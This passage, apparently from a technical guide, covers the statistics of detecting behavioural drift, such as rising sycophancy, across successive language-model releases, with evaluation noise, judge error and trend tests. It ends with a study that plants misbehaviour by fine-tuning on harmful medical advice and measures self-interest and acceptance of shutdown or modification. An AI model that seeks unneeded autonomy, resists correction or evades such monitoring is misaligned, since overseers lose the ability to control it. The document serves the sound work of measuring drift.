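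Link and Hatfield raised this point in their criticism of the 1987 paper. In his reply, *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, Gerrodette (1991) agreed that the *t* distribution is right when the noise has to be estimated from a few points, but kept the simpler formula for cases where extensive sampling has already established the error of each point. The correction can be large. For an otter population growing by 10% a year, it lowers the calculated power of five single-flight surveys from 72% to about 42%.

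The correction usually applies to language models, because a developer may know the test error well and still have no independent estimate of τ. The eight releases in the example have 77% power after the correction, so a drift of 1 point per release takes nine releases to detect. A drift of 0.5 points takes 13. A drift of 0.25 points still takes 19, because with 17 degrees of freedom the test has nearly as much power as it would if *s* were known.

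### From releases to months

OpenAI released four Sol models between July and November 2026, about six weeks apart on average. The table converts the corrected figures to calendar time at that pace and at a slower one, still with *s* = 2.

| Drift per release | Releases needed | Time at one release every 6 weeks | Time at one every 3 months | Total drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9 | 11 months | 2 years | 8 points |
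| 0.5 points | 13 | 17 months | 3 years | 6 points |
| 0.25 points | 19 | 25 months | 4½ years | 4.5 points |

A slower drift takes longer to detect, but it has done less by the time the tester detects it.

So far the drift has come in equal steps per release. If it accumulates with time instead, say because a developer keeps training on newer user ratings, then what matters is the span the releases cover. With *n* releases spread evenly over a period *T*, the standard error of the slope is

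(*s* / *T*) × √(12(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1))).

Doubling the period *T* halves the standard error of the slope, while doubling the number of releases *n* within the same period divides it by only about 1.4 at best. If scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of *s* = 2 points, five quarterly releases over one year give a standard error of 0.21 points per month. Thirteen monthly releases over the same year would reduce it to 0.15. Continuing the quarterly releases for a second year would reduce it to 0.09, with only nine releases in total.

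Waiting longer between surveys delays detection. Gerrodette calculated the delay for an otter population growing by 5% a year, with two flights per survey. Annual surveys would detect the growth after eight surveys and seven years, when the population had grown by 41%. Surveys every third year would need only four rounds but take nine years, by which time the population would have grown by 55%. A tester who skips two releases out of three likewise runs fewer tests but detects drift later, and if the behaviour is deception, the delay may matter more than the reduction in testing.

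Real releases are unevenly spaced, so the trend line should use their actual dates. Gerrodette's 1991 reply does this with a linear contrast, which weights each measurement by how far its date is from the average date. Two of the four Sol models came out only a week apart in the middle of the period, so they add little information about the slope. Even a tester who already knows that *s* = 2 could reliably detect drift across four releases on those dates only if it were at least about 1.8 points a month, or 8 points over the whole period.

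### When one release resembles the last

All these figures depend on the assumption that each release's deviation from the line is independent of its neighbours'. This is doubtful for language models because two successive releases may share a base model or most of their training data, so a release above the line will often be followed by another above it.

Atmospheric scientists know this problem well, because an unusually warm month often follows another. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how many years of monthly data it takes to detect a trend of size ω when the noise has standard deviation σ and the correlation between one month and the next is φ:

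years needed ≈ [ (3.3 σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3).

The 3.3 corresponds to 90% power. With noise of 10% and a trend of 5% per decade, detection takes 16.3 years if the months are independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5. Positive correlation delays detection this much because it produces long runs above or below the average, which look like trends.

Their formula suits series of a hundred months or more and overstates the effect of correlation when there are only a handful of releases. Calculating the variance directly for *s* = 2 and φ = 0.5 raises the 8, 12 and 19 releases to about 9, 15 and 25. False alarms are the larger danger. An ordinary regression fitted to eight such releases with no trend will find a trend nearly one time in five instead of one in twenty. The correlation makes the slope less certain and also brings the points closer to the fitted line, so the noise looks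 smaller than it is.

The tester also cannot easily measure φ and correct for it. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' examples, detecting the trend in a series of ozone measurements would take about 14 years. With φ estimated from only two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for the 14-year figure would be 9 to 20 years. Those two years contain 24 data points, more than most series of releases are likely to have.

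In the extreme case, releases that deviate from a trend line do not return to it. Suppose the developer builds each release by further training the last one, and each round of training moves the sycophancy rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, up or down with equal chance. After seven rounds, the rate will typically be about 5 points from where it started. Users would see a real and lasting change, even though the training has no tendency to move the rate in one direction. To detect an average change of 1 point per release amid this much random variation, a tester would need about 33 releases, even with perfect measurements.

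### When the measuring instrument changes

Over a long series, the testers also have time to change the test. They may replace the judge (the language model that scores the answers) or rewrite some items. Suppose a new judge takes over after the fourth of eight releases and scores each later release 3 points higher than the old judge would have. A straight line fitted through all eight scores would rise by 0.57 points per release even if the models had not changed.

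Weatherhead and colleagues studied the same problem in weather stations, where replacing an instrument can shift the readings and create a false trend. An analyst who knows the date of the change can remove the false trend by allowing for a jump in level at that date, but must then estimate the slope from the trend within the periods before and after it. A change at the midpoint of the series roughly doubles the standard error of the slope and adds about 50% to the years needed to detect a trend.

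Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while recovers much of the lost precision. In one ten-year example, the jump between instruments multiplied the standard error by 1.8, and a good overlap comparison cut that factor to 1.2. Language-model testers can easily make this comparison by keeping every old response and having both the old and new judges score it.

If the tester suspects that the models themselves jumped, comparing the averages before and after the jump can be more sensitive than fitting a sloping line. With four releases on each side and *s* = 2, this comparison detects a step of a little under 5 points with 80% power. The date of the jump has to come from outside the data, for example from a developer's announcement of a new training method. Hirsch, Alexander and Smith insist on this in USGS's *Branch of Systems Analysis Technical Memorandum 91.1* (1991), which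 reviews trend tests for river water. An analyst who picks the split with the biggest difference, and then tests that difference, no longer has a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Ranks and regression

Linear regression is the natural first choice because it estimates the size of the drift and handles unevenly spaced release dates. In a short series, however, one extreme release near either end can tilt the fitted line.

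The Mann-Kendall test uses only the order of the results. It takes every pair of releases, scores +1 if the later one has the higher rate and −1 if it has the lower, and adds up the scores. Without a trend, every ordering of the releases is equally likely, so the tester can compute the *p*-value by counting orderings.

With only four releases, a two-sided trend test that uses only the order of the rates cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Four rates have 24 possible orders, and the test must count both the order in which they rise every time and the order in which they fall every time. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, however large the rise. Five releases have 120 possible orders, so the *p*-value can be as low as 2/120, or 0.017.

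| Releases | Possible orders | Smallest two-sided *p* | Out-of-order pairs permitted at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | Cannot reach 5% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 1 of 15 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0004 | 3 of 21 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 5 of 28 |

Published tables can seem to contradict this when they use one-sided tests. EarthSoft's table for its environmental software lists a perfect ordering of four values at 95% confidence, based on a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. That p-value is valid only if the tester decided in advance to look only for rises.

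Discarding the sizes of the differences loses surprisingly little accuracy. USGS's memorandum compared regression with the Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, which usually accompanies Mann-Kendall. In simulations with 36 points and normal noise, the Sen slope's typical error was less than 10% larger than regression's. When a fifth of the points came from a second, more variable source, the Sen slope's error was almost 20% smaller than regression's. With six points, the two methods had nearly equal errors.

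The Mann-Kendall test works less well when differences are trivial, because it counts a rise from 20.1% to 20.2% as much as one from 20% to 30%, even if the test error is 3 points. *Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty* (2021) describes blood-donation data in which counting trivial differences this way sometimes hid clearly visible trends, and proposes scoring a pair of measurements only when the difference between them is large enough to be meaningful.

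Using ranks doesn't solve the problem of correlated releases either, because the counting argument requires every order to be equally likely, and correlation makes smooth runs more likely than jagged ones. For longer series, software replaces the counting with a normal approximation, and *On the Gaussian distribution of the Mann-Kendall tau* (2025) proves that this approximation fails for some strongly autocorrelated series, no matter how many points there are.

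### Using several model families

Developers often maintain several model lines at once, such as large, medium and small. Each line may have too few releases to test for a trend alone, but together they can provide enough evidence.

Pooling all the releases into one series can produce a false trend. If the small models flatter users more than the large ones, and the developer released most of the small models recently, the pooled series will rise even though flattery is steady within each family. A within-family permutation test avoids this. The tester computes a trend score for each family and adds the scores, then shuffles the release order within each family many times to see how often chance gives a total at least as extreme as the observed one.

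Hirsch, Slack and Smith devised the Seasonal Kendall test for trends in rivers in *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data*. It compares each month's data only with data from the same month in other years, then combines the results across months.

Two model families with four releases each can show a significant trend when tested together, even though neither series is long enough to reach significance alone. Together they have 24 × 24 = 576 possible orderings. If both rise at every release, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/576, or 0.003. If a single pair is out of order, it is 0.024.

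The calculation assumes that the families change independently. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna together, and if the two share training data or methods, a rise in both may be one event counted twice. In that case it is safer to shuffle whole generations, keeping models released together in the same group. Four generations have only 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is again 0.083.

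Families may also drift at different speeds or in different directions. According to *Consequences of ignoring spatial variation in population trend*, wildlife researchers commonly leave similar variation between locations out of their power calculations, although it should be expected to lower power. For a claim about a developer's models in general, adding a third family can help more than adding a few releases to the first two.

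### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

A hierarchical model can represent all these sources of variation at once. In Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, present a framework and software for doing this with AI evaluations. It works on individual answers. For drift, a tester could write the probability *p* of a sycophantic answer as

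log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × release + release effect + item effect.

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 and so suits rare behaviours better than a straight line. The release effect is the scatter between releases, and the model estimates its size together with the slope. With several families, each has its own slope, and partial pooling moves the poorly measured slopes towards the average of the rest.

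Luettgau and colleagues say the framework can handle differences between model families and between runs at different times. Their worked examples concern ability tests, though, and none follows a behaviour through a series of releases. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a short summary of the work, the method found differences similar to those from ordinary *t*-tests when comparing two models, but gave a fuller picture of the uncertainty.

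A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, reports that methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates, which could lead to false differences between models. On a test of AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters.

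None of this adds information about τ beyond what the releases contain. Five releases leave three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for *s* runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. A Bayesian model has to make up for the missing information with its prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible beforehand. If a trend appears under one reasonable prior for τ and vanishes under another, the series is too short to determine whether the trend is real. Results from the same developer's other model families can provide a better prior.

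An analyst needs an equivalence bound to conclude that two estimates are equivalent, even when their intervals overlap fully. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that full overlap is enough, but two releases tested on only 20 prompts each will often have intervals so wide that they overlap almost completely.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for small evaluations, uses conventional rather than Bayesian statistics, though it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian side. For detecting drift, the choice between the two approaches matters less than whether the analysis includes the scatter between releases. A plain regression on eight release averages includes it, because the averages scatter around the line, but a more complex model of 8,800 answers leaves it out if the model has no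 release effect.

### Comparing with the last release or with a fixed one

Developers usually decide whether to ship a new release before they have data from eight earlier ones. A natural check is to compare the new release with the previous one. Suppose this check has a minimum detectable effect of 5 points, and sycophancy rises by 1 point with every release.

The standard error of each comparison is 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. A 1-point rise is 0.56 standard errors, so the check detects it about 9% of the time, when 5% would occur by chance. Ten such rises add up to 10 points, twice the minimum detectable effect, and each of them probably passes. The chance of at least one alarm in ten checks is roughly 60%, but it would be about 40% with no drift at all, so a single alarm is weak evidence. (Repeated testing needs its own alarm rules for this reason.)

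The measurements are good enough. If the tester ran the same test on every release and kept the results, the ten differences between successive releases add up exactly to the difference between the first release and the last. The tester loses this information by reducing each difference to "no significant change" and starting afresh with the next release.

An anchor release is an old release that the tester compares with every later release. When the same test is used to compare a new release with the anchor, the power to detect the drift is 9% after one rise, 20% after two, 39% after three and 80% after five. After ten rises, detection is almost certain.

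Medical researchers call the corresponding problem bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if it is not much worse than the existing one, and it may then become the standard for the next. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* describes two ways to set the permitted loss. One requires the new drug to keep a certain percentage of the existing drug's effect. If that percentage is 80, three generations of drugs could leave just over half of the original benefit. The other requires a minimum advantage over placebo, which holds every generation to the same standard because the placebo stays the same.

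Any error in measuring the anchor enters every later comparison. If the anchor scores 1 point too low, every later release looks 1 point worse than it is. The anchor is therefore worth testing more heavily. Giving it four times as many prompts as the other releases lowers the minimum detectable effect in the example from 5 points to about 4.

Adding prompts doesn't correct for an anchor whose true rate was unusually low for its time. A 5-point gap would still show that the new release is more sycophantic than the anchor, but it would be weaker evidence of a trend. With τ = 1.6, the gap has to reach about 8 points before the test can reliably support the claim of a trend. Averaging several early releases to form the baseline reduces this problem.

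Fitting a line through all the releases detects a trend in fewer releases than comparing any two, and its advantage grows as the drift slows. If *s* = 2 is known in advance, comparing the newest release with the first takes 9 releases to detect a drift of 1 point per release, 17 for half a point and 33 for a quarter. Fitting a line takes 8, 12 and 19 for the same drifts.

Comparing each release with its predecessor remains the best way to locate a sudden change. The check with a 5-point minimum detectable effect would detect a 7-point jump about 97% of the time, at the release where it happened. Comparing with the anchor could also detect a change at that release, but after years of slow drift it could not show whether the latest release or the ten before it caused the change.

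## How noisy evaluations prove to be in repeated runs

The calculations so far have used assumed values for the noise in a test. Several research teams have measured it by running the same models many times. Most used capability tests, which score answers as right or wrong, so the amount of noise they found may not be the same in tests of sycophancy, refusals or deception.

### Response noise and item noise

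Miller divided the noise in a score into item noise, from the choice of items, and response noise, from the randomness of answers, but used hypothetical values. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives real values and calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

Wang's all-pairs method calculates the variance of the item-by-item difference between the two models in every pair that answered the same test. It splits that variance into its two parts when the test has several answers per item. Wang applied it to more than 100,000 pairs, enough to show whether a noise level is typical of a test or specific to one pair of models.

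The total noise was predictable. With one answer per item, the variance of the difference between two models was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of them. The variance would be twice as large if the models answered separate items, so pairing roughly halved it, in line with Kotawala's median factor of 2.15.

In these paired comparisons, response noise was usually larger than item noise. Pairing cancels much of the item noise but none of the response noise, so most of what remains is the kind that repeated answers can average away. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

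| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items, one answer each | 6 | 11 |
| Separate items, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Same items, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Same items, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives the observed difference needed for significance. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 16 points in the first row and about 3 to 6 in the last.

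Averaging helps most when two models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix 500 real software bugs, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error from item noise was only a sixth of that from response noise. With one answer per item, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each item over five consecutive stages of training raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. Successive releases are presumably less alike than these two runs, so the gain from averaging is likely to be smaller.

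### How far scores move from run to run

Because AI agents work through a task in many steps, their runs have more opportunities to diverge than those of a model that answers one question. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The configurations combined three models, two scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files) and two temperatures.

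The standard deviation of the score between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Within a set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

These figures count only run noise, so they apply to the 500 bugs in the test and leave out item noise, which is the uncertainty about how the agents would do on other bugs. Wang's results suggest how large item noise might be. If it is a sixth of the noise in a single-run comparison, 36 runs of each agent are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 points on bugs in general. If it is half, which is towards the upper end of what Wang typically found on a mathematics test, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 3.1 points.

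Testers can estimate run noise with fewer than ten runs. They often take the standard deviation of the total scores from a few runs, but five totals give a very rough estimate. It is better to calculate the variance of the answers to each item across runs, average it over the items, and divide by the number of items. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from this method had about 1/500 the variance of the estimate from total scores.

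That calculation assumes that chance affects each item separately. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It reports 30 runs on each of six tasks for 12 models, and for 10 reasoning strategies applied to a single small model. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in item scores. Most of the noise was specific to individual items, so a larger test averages it out.

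Rankings from single runs were unreliable. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the leading strategy outscored the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the leading model did so in 88%.

### When repeats stop helping

Testers gain less from repeated runs when the model answers each item consistently. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompt templates and five runs of each. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed 80% of the time, so there was little response noise to average out.

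The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between items, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. Repeats cannot remove this variance, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model (√0.74 ≈ 0.86) and 23% for the least consistent model.

Zhou and colleagues' limit does not contradict Wang, because it applies to the score of one model, where pairing does not reduce the item noise. Suppose two models each have an intraclass correlation of 0.74, and the correlation between their item averages is 0.9. Pairing removes nine tenths of the item noise, and unlimited repeats would then cut the standard error of the difference by just over half.

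In that example, response variance starts at about 3.4 times the remaining item variance. Averaging three or four answers per item makes the two roughly equal, and further answers help less. Going from four answers to eight reduces the standard error by 12%, whereas doubling the number of items would reduce it by 29% with the same total number of responses.

The best number of answers per item, according to Zhou and colleagues, depends on what a new item costs:

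√[(response variance / item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a response)].

If writing and checking an item costs as much as ten responses, this gives about two answers per item when measuring one typical model from the study. For the paired example above, it gives about four per item from each release. The number would be much higher for a deception scenario that takes an expert a day to write.

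A tester needs at least two answers per item to estimate the two kinds of noise, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. They ran the models at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Response noise would probably be larger at the higher temperatures common in ordinary use, so repeats would help more.

### Small average changes can hide large item changes

Even successive releases can differ in which items are hard for them. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two pairs of successive small open models, asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0.7. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

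Cacioli then used the reliable change index to find items that had changed. The index divides a change in score by its standard error, and clinical psychologists use it to judge whether a patient has improved. From Llama 3 to 3.1, 11.0% of the items improved and 10.3% got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse. (Some passages in the paper give higher counts for Llama, but those do not fit its figure for the average change per item.) The Llama models were always wrong or always right on 52% of the items, and the Qwen models on 67%, so the changes were concentrated in the rest.

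Some of these changes are probably noise. The index used one standard error for every item, which is too small for items of medium difficulty. If a model's chance of answering an item correctly stayed at 50%, the index would still count that item as changed about half the time. But many of the shifts were too large for this to explain. About 300 items for Llama and 470 for Qwen moved by at least 40 percentage points, and the median shift among Qwen's changed items was 90 points.

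Changes like these limit what a paired test can detect, because neither pairing nor repeats remove them. By a rough calculation from Cacioli's averages, the item changes between the Qwen models keep the minimum detectable effect at about 2.5 points with 2,000 items, however often the tester repeats them. The observed gain was only slightly larger, at 2.8 points.

For Qwen, item changes also make up at least four fifths of the variance in a comparison with one answer per item, the reverse of Wang's usual pattern. For Llama, response noise is larger. Repeats may therefore help more with minor updates than with new generations, although two pairs of small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

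The models also got worse at different subjects, Llama 3.1 at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while both improved elsewhere. If sycophancy varied in the same way, a release could flatter users more about their health and less about their politics with almost no change in its overall sycophancy rate.

Collecting a single answer per item at temperature zero is a poor way to find such changes. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the items that the ten-answer method counted as changed, and a quarter of the items it flagged had not reliably changed.

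### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

NAAIMES warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, when a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run standard deviations of at least a point at temperature zero, no smaller than at the usual settings. Potatmitis and colleagues also found no reduction in variance at temperature zero.

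Identical requests can get different answers because computers round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. A tester's results can therefore vary with how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) both credit Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this dependence on batch size in 2025 as the main reason for the differing answers.

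The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and everything after that token can then change too. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run put its patch in the wrong place, and the second fixed the bug.

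Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four open models while varying the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points across twelve setups. On the AIME'24 competition, which has only 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

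Refusals also vary between runs at temperature zero. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, with five runs at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Over all twenty runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Over the five runs at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, though some of those changes came from the judge.

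The unstable requests were mostly borderline ones. Llama 3.1 was inconsistent on 89% of requests for copyrighted material but on none of the requests about self-harm. A refusal test of blatantly harmful requests would have little response noise, but it would be slow to detect a change in how a model handles unclear cases.

Repeats average out server noise only if conditions on the server vary between them. If a tester makes all the runs in one quiet hour, the results may be similar to each other and still differ from those for the next release. People who run open models on their own machines can use 32-bit arithmetic or software that gives the same result for any batch size, though either is slower. Customers of a hosted service can't control this, but they can spread their runs over several days.

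### Judges contradict themselves and each other

Most behaviour tests rely on a judge, and judges make errors. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges score the same stored responses ten times at temperature zero. When the judges picked the better of two responses, two verdicts on the same pair disagreed between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge and the test. Larsen compared pairs of identical responses using a judge at its default temperature. The judge gave different verdicts on the two responses in 0.4% of pairs from one model and 3.6% from another.

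Random errors of this kind have little effect on the score of a large test. If two verdicts on the same response disagree 5% of the time, rejudging a 1,000-item test changes its score by only about half a point. The usual standard error already includes this noise, because it is calculated from the noisy verdicts. In Ayyagari's experiments, the limited number of prompts added far more uncertainty to the rankings than the judges' inconsistency did.

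Consistent errors are more serious because adding items or repeats does not shrink them. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 responses, and their labels matched on 89% of them. The published counts give a refusal rate of 87.0% with one judge and 80.4% with the other, so switching judges between releases could look like a 6.6-point fall in refusals. Updating a judge to a new version can also shift scores. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the average score for the same answers fell from 8.3 to 7.6 out of 10.

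Judges agree more about some behaviours than others. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 when the judges assessed whether a model gave way in a debate, but only 0.36 when they assessed whether it went along with a user's false assumption. Verdicts also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

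Keeping the same judge throughout cancels any error that affects both releases equally, but the judge's errors still make a real change look smaller. Suppose a judge flags 90% of sycophantic answers and 5% of the others. A true rise from 20% to 24% then appears as a rise from 22% to 25.4%. If each release is tested on a separate set of items, detecting this rise takes about 45% more items than with a perfect judge.

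A judge may also treat some models differently from others. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank its own answers above those of a rival model on one test. Ayyagari suggests that it may have favoured its own answers, or that the judges may have treated cut-off answers differently. If a new release adopts a style that the judge scores more highly, its score could improve even if the behaviour being measured stays the same.

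### What the usual standard error leaves out

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much error comes from the choice of judge and prompt. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The safety test used 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts. Messing had three judges score every response with five wordings of the judging prompt, at several temperatures and with eight repeats. Because the design covered every combination, a statistical model could separate each factor's contribution. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. Prompt wording had an overall effect of under 0.5%, but differences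 in how judges reacted to the wordings added 12.4%.

Adding items can't reduce the error from relying on one judge and one wording. In a simulation based on human votes between chatbots, the usual 95% intervals performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average result over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a single judge's result. On the safety test, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

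Messing's correction accounts for uncertainty about how the results would differ with other judges and wordings. A tester who compares two releases using the same judge and wording needs to allow for less uncertainty, because a strict judge lowers both scores. However, Messing's statistical model does not estimate how much judges differ in their treatment of particular language models, which is the error most likely to distort a comparison of releases.

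The wording of the test questions had a modest effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have made wording the largest source of error. Huang and Zhang's results for gpt-5-mini suggest that behaviour tests may be more sensitive to wording, but their prompts varied in the pressure they put on the model as well as in phrasing.

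Using the same wording for every release does not cancel the effect of wording if the releases react to it differently. Messing found a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents, where some models did better with one scaffold and some with another. These differences had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A comparison under a single scaffold includes this error, and repeated runs with that scaffold will not reveal it.

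### The luck of the training run

Training also involves chance. A random seed determines details such as the order of the training data, so two models trained from the same recipe with different seeds will not behave identically. When Wang compared pairs of such models, they differed significantly more often on one question-answering test than response and item noise would explain, but less often than expected on a test of common sense.

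Models trained with different seeds really do differ, and these differences add to the scatter between releases that limits trend tests. Measuring them requires training the same model several times, which is very expensive for a large one. An outside tester usually sees only one model per recipe, and so can't tell whether a difference between releases came from the seed or from a deliberate change.

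### Sources of noise compared

In this table, only Larsen's sizes come from a test of model behaviour. Ayyagari's come from tests of answer quality, and the rest come from capability tests.

| Source of noise | Measured size | Does pairing remove it? | Do repeats remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 59% to 95% of the variance of single answers (Zhou and colleagues) | Mostly, if both releases find the same items hard | No |
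| Items that change between versions | 21% and 28% of items, some of it noise (Cacioli) | No | No |
| Random responses | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points per run of 500 tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Server and hardware at temperature zero | Standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points on 500 problems (Yuan and colleagues); 5% to 12% of refusal labels change, partly because of the judge (Larsen) | No | Only if conditions vary between repeats |
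| Prompt wording | 1.4 points between the best and worst of four wordings (Messing) | Yes, if it affects both releases equally | No |
| Judge contradicting itself | 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts (Ayyagari); 0.4% to 3.6% (Larsen) | No | Yes, if the judge scores each response again |
| Choice of judge | 6.6 points in the refusal rate (Larsen) | Yes, if the judge makes the same errors on both releases | No |
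| Training seed | More than chance on one test, less on another (Wang) | No | No |

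## How small a planted change the tests can find

Repeated runs show how noisy a test is, but not whether it would detect a real change. To check that, researchers can plant a change of known size in a model. They put the same questions to the altered and unaltered versions, and a judge scores the answers without knowing which version wrote them. They also run a null test, which compares the unaltered model with itself and should show no difference apart from noise.

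### Harmful medical advice in measured doses

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied this design to two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. Kaplan fine-tuned both (trained them a little further) on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The answers were all correct in one version, while a chosen share of them, up to 100%, was subtly harmful in the others. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only this share, the dose, varied.

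Training on narrow harmful material can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, so most of the test questions had nothing to do with medicine. One set, or battery, measured self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Another measured whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. These two batteries had 30 questions each, with every question worded six ways. A third had 35 harmful requests, each worded one way. Every model answered each prompt twice. Kaplan treated the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as independent and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions.

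The baseline was the model trained on correct advice, not the original model, because harmless training also changes behaviour. After training on correct medical advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points. With the original model as the baseline, that fall would also have been counted as an effect of the harmful answers.

### An unchanged model should read zero

The null test compares the two sets of answers from each model. Kaplan had 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case for the oversight battery and in none for harmful requests.

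Passing this test shows that the intervals are about the right width for answers collected in the same session. It doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a biased judge would treat both sets of answers the same way. Conditions can also differ between sessions. The original Qwen's self-interest rate varied by up to about 3 points when Kaplan ran it on different servers. Someone comparing releases tested months apart would have to rerun the old release to see this variation.

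The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an earlier study of ways to make models cheaper to run. That study included a second null test, using an acceleration technique that in theory leaves the model's output unchanged. During development, this test exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

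In the self-interest comparisons, the judge's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. This holds only for random errors, because the 2% to 16% comes from having one judge score the same answers twice. It doesn't include the effect of the choice of judge or any errors the judge makes consistently. For example, Kaplan's judge correctly labelled only 77% of the medical answers that were known to be harmful.

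### The smallest shifts the batteries could detect

| Battery and model | Share of aligned answers | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | About 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off | About 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 |
| Self-interest, Llama | About 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 |
| 35 harmful requests, both models | Varies | 11 to 23 |

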